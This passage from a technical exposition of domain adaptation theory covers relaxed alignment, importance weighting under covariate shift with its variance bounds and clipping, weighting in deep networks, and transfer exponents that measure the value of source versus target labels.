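A flagged share of 57.5% gives an estimated frequency of about 1.3%. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 2.6 points, more than twice the true frequency. The network's AUC was also lower on NIH films, which pure label shift can't explain, so the rates used in the estimate would not stay the same either.

### Relaxed alignment

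Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the target frequencies by asking for less. They require only that no feature value be more than 1 + β times as likely in the target as in the source. The source may then contain features that are rare or absent in the target, and the bound becomes

e_T(h∘g) ≤ (1 + β)·e_S(h∘g) + E_T|f_S − f_T|

A perfect predictor can exist only if β is large enough to allow for the change in label frequencies. Moving from Mount Sinai to NIH, where pneumonia is rarer, requires a β of at least 0.5. Moving in the opposite direction requires at least 27.5, and at that value a source error of 1% allows a target error of 28.5% even if the labelling rules agree.

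In one version of the method, each training step uses only the source examples that look most like the target, which is a fifth of them when β = 4. The table gives this version's accuracy on digits, with a balanced source and a target that contains either half or all of the digit classes.

| Source → target | Target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
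| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four cases with missing digits. The relaxed version did better than no adaptation in all six cases, though only slightly in one, and it did worse than DANN on one of the two balanced targets. The results also varied with β and with the variant of the method, and a user without target labels has no direct way to choose either.

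Relaxed alignment still permits the reversed labels in Zhao and colleagues' example, so Wu and colleagues also assume that each cluster of target inputs is connected, has a single label and overlaps with the source. For instance, the source might contain small and medium cats and dogs, and the target medium and large ones. A continuous feature map can't split a connected cluster between two separated regions. If the features keep the source classes apart and satisfy the relaxed condition, large dogs must therefore map to the same region as the medium dogs, and a predictor with no source error has no target error. The assumption fails in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the target is a single connected interval that contains both labels and doesn't overlap with the source.

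### When alignment helps

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, states that domain-adversarial training needs features that preserve the label information and discard only irrelevant differences between domains. It adds that no alignment can make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad. Strictly, the target error is at least λ_g minus the source error, so it could still be small for a predictor with high source error, but training on source labels pushes that error down.

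In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying mass-shooting risk across data sources, adversarial training (DANN) kept some predictive signal even though most features in the target data had the value "Unknown". Matching the variances and correlations of the features failed, and so did reweighting the source examples. The paper suggests that DANN needs only some shared part of the features that still predicts the label, though it calls its result positive but modest.

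*Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) trained with and without a class-wise alignment term, which pulls target features towards a typical feature vector for each class, on five tasks. On average, the term raised mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks images for each label, by 0.86 points. It raised precision by 4.70 points when the target was clip art, but lowered it by 1.44 points on a transfer between two collections of scenes. The paper attributes the drop to source features that already grouped the scenes well, which left the term little to add. It checked this by comparing the features with the true target labels, which a practitioner would not have when deciding whether to use the term.

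*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) similarly notes that adversarial alignment can impair transfer when removing the differences between domains distorts useful structure in the features. The chest X-ray networks face this risk. It is easy to tell from a film which hospital it came from and whether a portable scanner took it, but portable films come from sicker patients. Removing information about the scanner from the features may therefore also remove signs of how ill the patient is.

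## When does reweighting the source data correct for a shift in inputs?

Reweighting changes how much each source example counts in training. It leaves the inputs unchanged, whereas aligning features can discard information that the target task needs. If bedside X-rays are rare at the source hospital and common at the target, each bedside film gets more weight. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analysed when this helps a statistical model and when it only adds noise.

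### The identity

Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the densities of the source and target inputs. The importance weight of an input is w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in both domains, so the average weighted loss on the source is

E_S[w(x)·ℓ(h(x), y)] = Σ_y ∫ [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y) · p(y|x) · p_S(x) dx

= Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) · p(y|x) · p_T(x) dx = e_T(h)

The source density cancels only where it is positive, so without overlap the weighted average leaves out part of the target error.

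The sample version is the weighted error

ê_w(h) = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i)·ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

For a predictor fixed in advance, each term has expected value e_T(h), so their average is an unbiased estimate of e_T(h) at any sample size.

The earlier predictor gets 2% of standing X-rays and 20% of bedside X-rays wrong. At the source hospital, 90% of films are standing, and at the target 10% are. Suppose films of each kind look alike at the two hospitals. A standing film then has weight 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and a bedside film has weight 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted source error is 0.9·(1/9)·0.02 + 0.1·9·0.20 = 0.182, which equals the target error. The unweighted source error is 3.8%.

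### The variance of the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. The variance of ê_w(h) is

( E_S[w²ℓ²] − e_T(h)² ) / n

For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the reweighted average loss is at most E_S[w²]/n, where E_S[w²] is the second moment of the weights and n is the sample size. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), call this second moment d_2. It equals 2 raised to the power of the second-order Rényi divergence, which measures how far the target distribution is from the source. When the two distributions are identical, d_2 is 1.

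In the X-ray example, d_2 is 0.9/81 + 0.1·81 ≈ 8.1. With 1,000 labelled source films, the weighted estimate of the 18.2% error has a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for an estimate from 1,000 labelled target films.

Practitioners often express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, n/d_2, which they estimate from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 123, but this is a rule of thumb because it ignores how the errors vary with the weights. For this predictor, 1,000 source films are as informative as about 94 target films.

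### The bound of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri

A learner needs the weighted error to be close to the target error for every predictor in H at once. If no weight exceeds M and H is finite, Cortes and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

e_T(h) ≤ ê_w(h) + 2M·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(3n) + √[ 2·d_2·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n ]

The largest weight M appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, so d_2 matters more for large samples. With the X-ray weights, 10,000 films, a million predictors and 95% confidence, the term with M is 0.01 and the term with d_2 is 0.17.

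Weights often have no upper limit. For that case, the same paper gives a bound that requires only a finite d_2 and weights that are never 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

e_T(h) ≤ ê_w(h) + 2^(5/4) · √d_2 · [ (p·ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8)

Here p is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, which for the 0–1 loss equals the VC dimension of H. Ignoring the logarithm, the margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4. For p = 3 and d_2 = 8.1, the margin is 0.80 with 10,000 examples and 0.16 with a million. Kouw and Loog restate the theorem with the Rényi divergence itself under the square root, where the original has its exponential, d_2. For large shifts, this makes the bound look far tighter than it is.

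Some dependence on d_2 is unavoidable. If the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough, and H contains a predictor that is always wrong, then there is a small fixed probability that the weighted error of some predictor in H differs from its target error by at least √((d_2 − 1)/4n). Results based on the transfer exponent, which measures how slowly target error falls as source error falls, can hold without bounded weights.

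### Two shifts between normal distributions

Let source inputs be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let target inputs be normal with mean 0 and variance v. For v below 2,

d_2 = 1/√( v·(2 − v) )

d_2 is 1.15 at v = 1.5, 2.3 at v = 1.9 and 7.1 at v = 1.99. When the target variance is at least twice the source variance, d_2 is infinite because the squared weight grows with x at least as fast as the source density falls, so the integral diverges. When the target is narrower than the source, d_2 is always finite, but it grows as the target shrinks towards a point.

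Cortes and colleagues give the example of a target whose standard deviation is 10 times the source's. Among 10,000 source examples, the one furthest from the centre is typically about 3.9 source standard deviations out. Its weight is about 180, while an example at the centre has weight 0.1. A few heavily weighted examples determine which predictor the learner picks, yet about 70% of the target lies further out than any of them.

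They also ran a two-dimensional experiment in which source and target were mixtures of normal distributions. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the critical ratio of 0.71, weighted training converged fairly quickly. At a ratio of 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

The second example keeps every variance at 1 and moves the mean by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 10,000 independent coordinates. If a single coordinate moves by μ, the weight is exp(μx − μ²/2) and its second moment is exp(μ²). For μ = 0.05 that is 1.0025, which would reduce an effective sample of 10,000 to 9,975. Second moments of independent coordinates multiply, so for all of them together

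d_2 = exp(10,000 · 0.05²) = e^25 ≈ 7 × 10^10

An effective sample size of one therefore takes about 72 billion source examples. Half of the target inputs have a weight above e^12.5, or about 270,000, but only one source example in 3.5 million does. A sample of a million source examples will probably contain none with a weight that high.

No single coordinate shifts noticeably, but together the shifts add up to a distance of 5 standard deviations, and the best domain classifier would distinguish source from target correctly 99.4% of the time. Zech and colleagues' classifier was more accurate than this at identifying which hospital a chest X-ray came from.

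### Weighting only what matters for the label

Most of those 10,000 coordinates may be unrelated to the label. If only ten are related to it, and the learner knows which, it can compute weights from those ten alone, and d_2 falls to 1.03. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops this idea for learned features. Jiao, Kang and colleagues train a feature map on source labels, estimate the density ratio of the features, and then fit a weighted predictor.

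The weight of a feature value is the source average of w(x) over all inputs with that value. Averaging cannot increase the second moment, so by this measure weighting on features is never noisier than weighting on raw inputs. The estimate stays unbiased if the probability of each label given the features is the same in both domains. Unlike domain-adversarial training, the method does not require the features to have the same distribution in both domains.

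Under smoothness conditions, Jiao and colleagues prove error rates that depend on the number of features d instead of the number of inputs p. For smoothness 2, reducing 20 inputs to 4 features improves the rate from n^(−1/12) to n^(−1/4). These rates assume that the features keep everything relevant to the label. A learned map may lose some of this information, which can create concept shift, as in the alignment examples. The general bound has terms for this loss. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest mean accuracy, but the comparison was with three versions of the same procedure with parts left out.

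### Trading variance for bias

Most practical methods shrink the large weights, even though this biases the estimate. The table shows several of them applied to the X-ray example with 1,000 source films. The true target error is 18.2%.

| Method | Weight of a standing film | Weight of a bedside film | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 3.8% | 0.6 points |
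| Full weights | 0.11 | 9 | 18.2% | 4.0 points |
| Full weights, self-normalised | 0.11 | 9 | 18.2% | 3.6 points |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 0.11 | 5 | 10.2% | 2.2 points |
| Square roots of weights, self-normalised | 0.33 | 3 | 11.0% | 2.1 points |

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit θ with θ. This lowers the estimate by the sum of (w − θ)·ℓ over the source examples whose weight exceeds θ, divided by the full sample size. The resulting bias can be tiny when the weights have light tails. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that if the weights have tails like a normal distribution's, a limit growing only like √(ln N) removes at most N^(−3) of the average weight, where N is the sample size. The result does not apply to the 10,000-coordinate example, because there the logarithm of the weight is normal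 and the weight itself has heavier tails than the proof allows.

In their experiment at the ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it increased the error. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are accurate than when they come from estimation errors. Replacing each weight with the average of its quantile worked better than clipping, and learning converged faster than with the full weights.

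Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of n. This introduces a bias that shrinks as 1/n and is about 0.01 percentage points in the X-ray example. Self-normalisation matters more when the shift is large. With 1,000 source examples in the 10,000-coordinate problem, the weights typically average about 0.05 instead of 1, so a predictor that is wrong on every input would appear to have an error of about 5%. Self-normalisation corrects that estimate to 100%, but a single example often carries about half the total weight.

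Shimodaira's compromise raises each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, also describe relative weights, p_T/((1 − λ)p_S + λp_T), which never exceed 1/λ. Practitioners usually choose the power or λ with an information criterion or weighted cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that picking a single power ignores the uncertainty about which one is right.

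### Estimating the weights

So far the weights have been known. In practice the learner has only samples of source and target inputs. It could estimate the two densities separately and divide, but according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* this tends to perform poorly, because density estimation is itself a hard problem. Several methods estimate the ratio directly:

- A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs estimates the probability c(x) that x came from the target. The weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
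- Kernel mean matching chooses non-negative weights, averaging about 1, that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample.
- KLIEP, the method of *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the weighted source. In practice this means maximising the average log-weight of the target inputs while the source weights average 1.
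- Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared error of the estimated ratio on source inputs.

All of these methods struggle when the domains are far apart, as Kimura and Hino note. For example, if the domain classifier's output c(x) is 0.99, the weight is 99, and if it is 0.999, the weight is 999, so an error that hardly affects the classifier's accuracy can change a weight tenfold. One proposed remedy, telescoping, builds a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target and multiplies the ratios between neighbouring datasets, which are easier to estimate.

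Ben-David and Urner's problem needs huge samples even though its weights are small, because no estimator can supply information that the samples lack. Reweighting can also backfire if the covariate shift or overlap assumption fails, as in the earlier threshold examples.

### When no weights are needed

Shimodaira proved that the density ratio is the best weight for large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x). When the model is correctly specified, unweighted maximum likelihood is best.

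Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why weighting does not change what the estimate converges to in a large sample, though uneven weights make it noisier in finite samples. At any input x, the true parameters give the lowest average log loss over the possible labels, because any other parameters raise that average by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters therefore minimise the loss under every distribution of inputs.

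Suppose source inputs are normal with variance 1, target inputs are normal with variance 1.5, and y is a slope times x plus noise. For large samples, the weighted least-squares estimate of the slope has 54% more variance than the unweighted one. If the target variance is 2 or more, E_S[w²] is infinite and the usual variance formula for the weighted slope no longer applies, while the precision of the unweighted slope is unchanged.

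Now let y = x³, with the same linear model. The best slope is 3 on the source and 4.5 on the target. An unweighted learner converges to 3, which gives a mean squared error of 23.6 on the target. A weighted learner converges to 4.5, which reduces that error to 20.3. The weights help here because no straight line fits x³ exactly, and they make the learner choose the line with the lowest average error on the target instead of the source.

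A flexible model is more likely to contain the true function, but flexibility alone does not determine whether weighting is needed. Jiao and colleagues cite work showing that unweighted kernel methods reach the best possible rate under some conditions. Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 result that weighting remains necessary for misspecified nonparametric models.

### What happens in neural networks

Large networks can usually fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still matter in that case. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Weighting by class corrects for label shift rather than covariate shift, but the weights enter the loss in the same way.

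Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), most weightings were indistinguishable from no weighting. The 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same weighting but different random starting points. The effect did not return when 5% of the training labels were flipped, which made the classes no longer separable, or when dropout switched off random units during training. An L2 penalty, which penalizes large network parameters, restored some of the effect. Removing images from one class, instead of weighting them down, also changed the predictions.

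The effect of the weights also faded slowly when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. This normally takes 3 or 4 epochs, but with extreme weights the predictions needed more than 100 epochs to settle. A practitioner who stops at the usual point may therefore still see an effect, but its size depends on when training stops. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades with training.

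A model with two parameters is enough to explain the result. Suppose there is one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1, and the model's score is θx + b, with positive scores meaning "positive". Give the positive example weight W and use the exponential loss, which behaves like the usual cross-entropy loss when scores are large:

W·exp(−(θ + b)) + exp(−(θ − b))

For a given θ, the best b is ½·ln W, so the boundary between the classes lies at x = −ln W/(2θ). With W = 256 and θ = 5 the boundary is at −0.55, which favours the positive class. But every increase in θ lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing θ. At θ = 100 the boundary is at −0.03, and as θ grows it tends to 0, halfway between the two points, whatever W is. An L2 penalty keeps θ finite, so the boundary stays shifted.

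The same happens for any linear model on data that a linear model can separate. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the one farthest from its nearest training point. The weights affect how fast it converges, and the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. If the data are not separable, the weights change the final solution, because reducing the error on some points increases it on others.

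Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the exponential tail of the loss. Multiplying exp(−m) by W amounts to subtracting ln W from the margin m, and this constant becomes negligible as margins grow. They propose losses that fall as an inverse power of the margin. In the two-point example, with a loss of 1/m, the best boundary is at −(√W − 1)/(√W + 1), or −0.88 for W = 256, however large θ becomes.

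In experiments with neural networks, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The theory behind it covers linear classifiers trained on imbalanced data and tested on a balanced target. The test error goes to 0 with enough data if the rare class is weighted by about the cube of the imbalance ratio, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. For a 10:1 imbalance, the rare class gets a weight near 1,000 instead of 10. Such weights control where the decision boundary falls, but the weighted training loss no longer estimates the target loss.

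The weighted training error would be a poor estimate of the target error, because a network that fits every training example has a weighted training error of 0 whatever its target error. The reweighting identity holds for a predictor chosen without looking at the examples, so it still applies to held-out source data. Weighted cross-validation uses it this way to choose between models, and PAC-Bayes bounds can include the weights too. The variance limits apply there as well. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which weighted estimates consistently came out below the true error, as one would expect when most samples lack the rare examples with the largest weights.

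## How much are source samples worth when some target labels are available?

Reweighting relies on unlabelled target inputs and the assumption of covariate shift. A hospital that pays a radiologist to label a few hundred of its own films depends less on such assumptions, because it can use the labels to test directly how well a predictor does there. It still has to decide how much weight to give a large sample from elsewhere relative to its own small one. Below, n_P is the number of labelled source examples, n_Q the number of labelled target examples, and d the VC dimension of H.

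### Training on a weighted mix

One option is to train on both samples and give the target error a weight α between 0 and 1:

ê_α(h) = α·ê_T(h) + (1 − α)·ê_S(h)

Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error of this method in their 2010 paper, building on Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. Let ĥ be the predictor in H that minimises ê_α, and h_T the one with the lowest target error. The 2007 theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

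e_T(ĥ) ≤ e_T(h_T) + 2·√[ ½·(α²/n_Q + (1 − α)²/n_P)·(d·ln(2n_P + 2n_Q) + ln(1/δ)) ] + 2·(1 − α)·(½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ)

The square root is the sampling error, and the last term is the bias from using source data. The weighted error gives the source error a weight of 1 − α, so by the HΔH bound it differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ). Both terms have a factor of 2 because the proof compares ĥ with h_T, and the error estimate for each can be off.

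With no bias, the best weight would be n_Q/(n_P + n_Q), which counts every example equally. Any bias pushes the best weight higher.

Blitzer and colleagues tested this on the Amazon reviews described earlier, again with clothing as the target. They dropped λ and replaced the complexity term with a constant C = 1,600. They also replaced the divergence with a score ζ, which is 0 when a linear classifier can't tell the two kinds of review apart and 1 when it separates them perfectly. The simplified formula is

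√[ C·(α²/n_Q + (1 − α)²/n_P) ] + (1 − α)·ζ

For DVD reviews ζ is 0.715. With 2,500 DVD reviews as the source, the formula gives these weights:

| Target reviews | Weight if every review counts equally | Weight that minimises the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 3,130 | 0.56 | 1 |

Once there are 3,130 target reviews, the formula gives zero weight to the DVD reviews, however many there are. Near α = 1, moving a little weight to the source lowers the sampling error at a rate of √(C/n_Q) and raises the bias at a rate of ζ, and neither rate depends on n_P. The two rates are equal at n_Q = C/ζ², so the source gets no weight from that point on. Kitchen appliance reviews are more like clothing reviews (ζ = 0.336), so their threshold is higher, at about 14,200 target reviews.

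The measured error curves had roughly the same shape as the formula, and the weights that minimised the formula gave low measured error. The best weight also moved towards 1 with more target reviews, as predicted. But the plotted experiments used at most 2,500 target reviews, so they did not directly test the predicted switch at 3,130.

### Why a symmetric distance misjudges transfer

The divergence in this bound is a fixed penalty that more source data doesn't reduce. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows that this can be far too pessimistic. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5 in both domains, and H contains all thresholds. A threshold's target error is then at most twice its source error, so a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%. The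 interval from 0 to 1 contains half the source and all of the target, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5. For a predictor with no source error, the HΔH bound on target error is therefore 0.5, even though the actual target error is 0.

The divergence is also the same in both directions, and transfer is not. In a simplified version of another of their examples, one distribution is uniform on [−1, 1], and the other has density |x| there, so it has few inputs near 0. The label switches at 0 in both. Half the divergence is 0.25 whichever distribution is the source. The predictors' errors tell the two cases apart:

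| Source | Target | Target error of a threshold with 1% source error |
|---|---|---|
| Density \|x\| | Uniform | 7.1% |
| Uniform | Density \|x\| | 0.02% |

When the source has few inputs near the boundary, a threshold can be some distance from the boundary and still make few source errors, but it makes more errors on a target with plenty of inputs there. Importance weights depend on the direction of transfer but not on H. If the source has density |x| and the target is uniform, the second moment of the weights is infinite, although a threshold learned on the source still transfers reasonably well. Weights can also be undefined when transfer is perfect. If the target inputs are the source inputs multiplied by 2, the two domains may have no inputs in common, but a linear classifier through the origin gives the same answer for x and 2x.

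### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe instead measure how fast target error falls as source error falls. Let h_S be the predictor in H with the lowest source error (if several tie, the one that does worst on the target). The number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C, every h in H satisfies

e_T(h) − e_T(h_S) ≤ C·[ e_S(h) − e_S(h_S) ]^(1/ρ)

*Limits of Model Selection Under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) uses this form. The smallest such ρ is the one of interest. In the example with inputs on [0, 2], ρ is 1 and C is 2. When the source has density |x| and the target is uniform, ρ is 2, because target error is proportional to the square root of source error. Swapping source and target gives ρ = ½. Hanneke and Kpotufe call the case ρ < 1 super-transfer, because source data can then be more useful than the same number of target examples.

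The ordinary guarantee says that n_P source examples bring the source error to within about (d/n_P)^(1/2) of the best in H. Raising this to the power 1/ρ converts it to target error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with both samples can reach

e_T(ĥ) − e_T(h_T) ≈ min{ (d/n_P)^(1/2ρ) + [e_T(h_S) − e_T(h_T)], (d/n_Q)^(1/2) }

The bracketed term is the excess target error of the best source predictor. It is zero if the same predictor is best in both domains, and more source data can't reduce it.

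No learner can improve on this rate in general. For any H with VC dimension at least 9 and any ρ of at least 1, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that every learner has some source–target pair on which its excess error is at least a constant times this minimum, with probability at least about 2%. So no learner can guarantee a faster rate on every pair with more than about 98% confidence. The proof constructs problems on the same d inputs that differ only in their labels. The problems are similar enough that samples of the given sizes rarely distinguish them, but different enough that a predictor suited to one does badly on another. Their 2020 proof covers problems in which the bracket is zero, and Hanneke and colleagues extended it to all values of the bracket.

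The powers of ½ are for the noisiest case. The general theorem uses a noise condition, which says that a predictor with nearly the lowest error must also agree with the best predictor on nearly all inputs. For the source, it requires

Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h_S(x)] ≤ c·[ e_S(h) − e_S(h_S) ]^β_P

and the target has the same condition with its own β_Q. Both exponents lie between 0 and 1. The condition always holds with β = 0. It holds with β = 1 if, for example, H contains the true labelling rule and a random 10% of labels are flipped, since each disagreement with the rule then adds 0.8 to the error. The rate for the source sample becomes (d/n_P)^(1/((2 − β_P)ρ)) and the one for the target sample (d/n_Q)^(1/(2 − β_Q)), so a clean problem with β = 1 has an error of about d/n instead of √(d/n).

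### What 100,000 source samples are worth

Setting the two parts of the minimum equal gives the number of target labels that would do as well as the source sample. If the best predictor is the same in both domains and β is 0 in both, that number is d·(n_P/d)^(1/ρ). For d = 10:

| ρ | Excess target error from 100,000 source samples | Equivalent target labels | Equivalent for 1,000,000 source samples |
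|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 100 | 180 |

These figures ignore constants, so only comparisons between them mean much. At ρ = 4, collecting ten times as much source data is worth about 80 extra target labels.

Source samples are worth even less when the best source and target predictors differ. If the best source predictor has an excess target error of 0.05, then at ρ = 1 the 100,000 source samples are worth about 2,800 target labels instead of 100,000. An unlimited number of source samples would be worth only 4,000.

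Label noise can matter as much as ρ. Suppose ρ = 1 and the source labels are much less noisy than the target labels (β_P near 1, β_Q = 0), as when carefully labelled laboratory data are used to learn about noisy field data. The 100,000 source samples are then worth about a billion target labels. If the noise levels are swapped, they are worth about 1,000.

The same calculation shows which labels to buy. To reach an excess error of 0.1, a hospital needs about 1,000 target labels. At ρ = 2 it could use 100,000 source labels instead, which is cheaper only if a source label costs less than a hundredth as much as a target label. At ρ = 4 it would need a billion source labels.

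### Relying on the better sample without knowing which it is

The best rate is the smaller of two error rates, one achievable with the source sample alone and the other with the target sample alone. So if it were known which sample was more informative, a learner could discard the other and still match the best rate up to constants. Combining the samples can still reduce the error by a constant factor. For example, if the source sample is worth 1,000 target labels and 1,000 real target labels are available, using both gives the equivalent of 2,000 labels, which cuts the error by a factor of about 1.4 compared with using either sample alone.

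In practice ρ is unknown, so a learner might train one predictor on each sample and keep whichever does better on held-out target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) explain in *Help Me Help You* that noise in the validation set limits this method to a rate of n_Q^(−1/2), even if the source sample is unlimited. For example, suppose there is only one possible input, whose label is 1 with probability 0.55 in both domains, and the source sample is large enough to settle that 1 is the better answer. With 25 target labels for training and 25 for validation, there is about a 9% chance that most labels are 0 in both sets. The learner then trains a target predictor that answers 0, prefers it in validation, and ends up with an error 10 points higher than necessary.

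If both domains contain only one input, which they label in opposite ways, and the source sample is larger, a predictor trained on the merged samples is always wrong on the target. A single noiseless target label would have been enough to get it right. Fine-tuning, which trains on the source and then adjusts the predictor on target data, fails on the same example if the adjustment can only choose among predictors that do well on the source. When the domains share a best predictor, fine-tuning reaches the better of the two rates.

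The method in the 2020 paper uses the target data as a filter:

1. Find the predictor with the lowest error on the target sample.
2. Keep every predictor in H whose target sample error is not significantly higher. The allowed difference depends on n_Q, on d and on how often the two predictors disagree on the target sample.
3. Among those, return the one with the lowest error on the source sample.

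Step 2 guarantees the target rate, because every predictor that passes the filter is close to the best one that the target sample can identify. If the best source predictor is also best for the target, it passes the filter with high probability. Step 3 then returns a predictor with nearly the lowest source error, which guarantees the source rate. The method never uses ρ or the noise exponents. In the one-input example, 25 labels are too few to rule out either answer, so both pass and Step 3 uses the source sample to choose the right one.

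If the best source and target predictors differ, a simpler variant reaches the full rate, including the bracketed term. It uses the source-trained predictor if that predictor passes the filter, and the target-trained predictor otherwise.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a procedure for buying labels when source and target labels have different prices. It spends equal amounts on both and doubles the budgets each round. After each round, it finds all the predictors whose performance on the source sample is statistically indistinguishable from that of the best one, and measures how often each disagrees with the best one on unlabelled target inputs. If the largest disagreement rate is small enough, the source sample is sufficient and buying stops. Buying can also stop after a similar test on the target sample. If the domains share a best predictor, the total cost is within constant and logarithmic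 factors of the cheaper of two options, buying only source labels or only target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical and leave the constants unspecified.

### Many sources, or many model classes

A learner can adapt to an unknown ρ with one source and one hypothesis class, but this can become impossible when it must also choose among many sources. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Multitask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2022) considers N tasks with n examples each, all sharing the same best predictor. A learner that knew how each task related to the target could often reach an error that falls as N grows, but without that knowledge no learner can guarantee an error that improves with N while n stays fixed. Knowing how the tasks rank by distance from the target is enough to get close to the best rate. The best combination may leave some tasks out, even though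 all of them share the same best predictor.

Suppose ten thousand hospitals each contribute one labelled film, and all the films show the same finding. Twenty hospitals always label it correctly, and the rest choose between two labels at random. A majority vote is right about 58% of the time. If nothing indicates which hospitals are reliable, no method does better, because only the number of votes for each label is informative. Knowing one reliable hospital would be enough to be right every time. Twenty films of the same finding from each hospital would also solve the problem, because a hospital that guesses would almost never give the same answer twenty times.

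Choosing a model class causes a similar problem. Hanneke and colleagues consider a nested series of classes, such as neural networks of increasing width, each with its own VC dimension, ρ and best source predictor. For networks with one hidden layer and a single input, they show that any non-decreasing list of exponents has a source and a target for which ρ follows that list as the network widens, while the excess target error of the best source predictor falls. A wider network can therefore contain a better predictor for the target and also make the source samples worth less.

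A learner that doesn't know the exponents can still match the rate of the smallest class that contains the best source predictor overall, but a learner told which class transfers best could do much better. The 2023 paper proves that no learner without this information can close the gap in general, even with only two classes of VC dimension 1. For example, with 100,000 noiseless source samples, 50 target labels, and exponents of 1 and 2, the rate is about 0.00001 for the informed learner and 0.003 for the uninformed one, ignoring constants. In the paper's construction, with probability at least 7/8, no sample falls in the small regions that would show which class has which exponent. Tuning an architecture on source data cannot reveal which class transfers best either.

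### When both samples together beat either one

According to *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025), Kpotufe and Martinet (2021) introduced a transfer exponent for nonparametric classification, where the learner has no fixed class H and assumes only that label probabilities vary smoothly with the input. The exponent compares how much probability the source and the target put on small neighbourhoods of each target input, so sparse source data matter anywhere in the target, not just near a boundary. Suppose the target is uniform on [0, 1] and the source has density a·x^(a−1), which is close to zero near x = 0 when a is large. With smoothness s, a source sample of size n_P is worth about n_P^((2s+1)/(2s+a)) target labels. For s = 1 and a = 4, 100,000 source samples are worth about 320.

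In 2022, Pathak and colleagues found that the best rate for regression is also that of the better sample alone. Zhou and Yang noticed that this is a worst case over many pairs of distributions, and that the worst pair in the proof is discrete. They instead fixed the pair of densities above and studied the best possible squared error when both domains have the same regression function. Combining the samples then improves the rate if a is greater than 2 + 1/(2s) and the target sample is smaller than the source sample, but not by too much.

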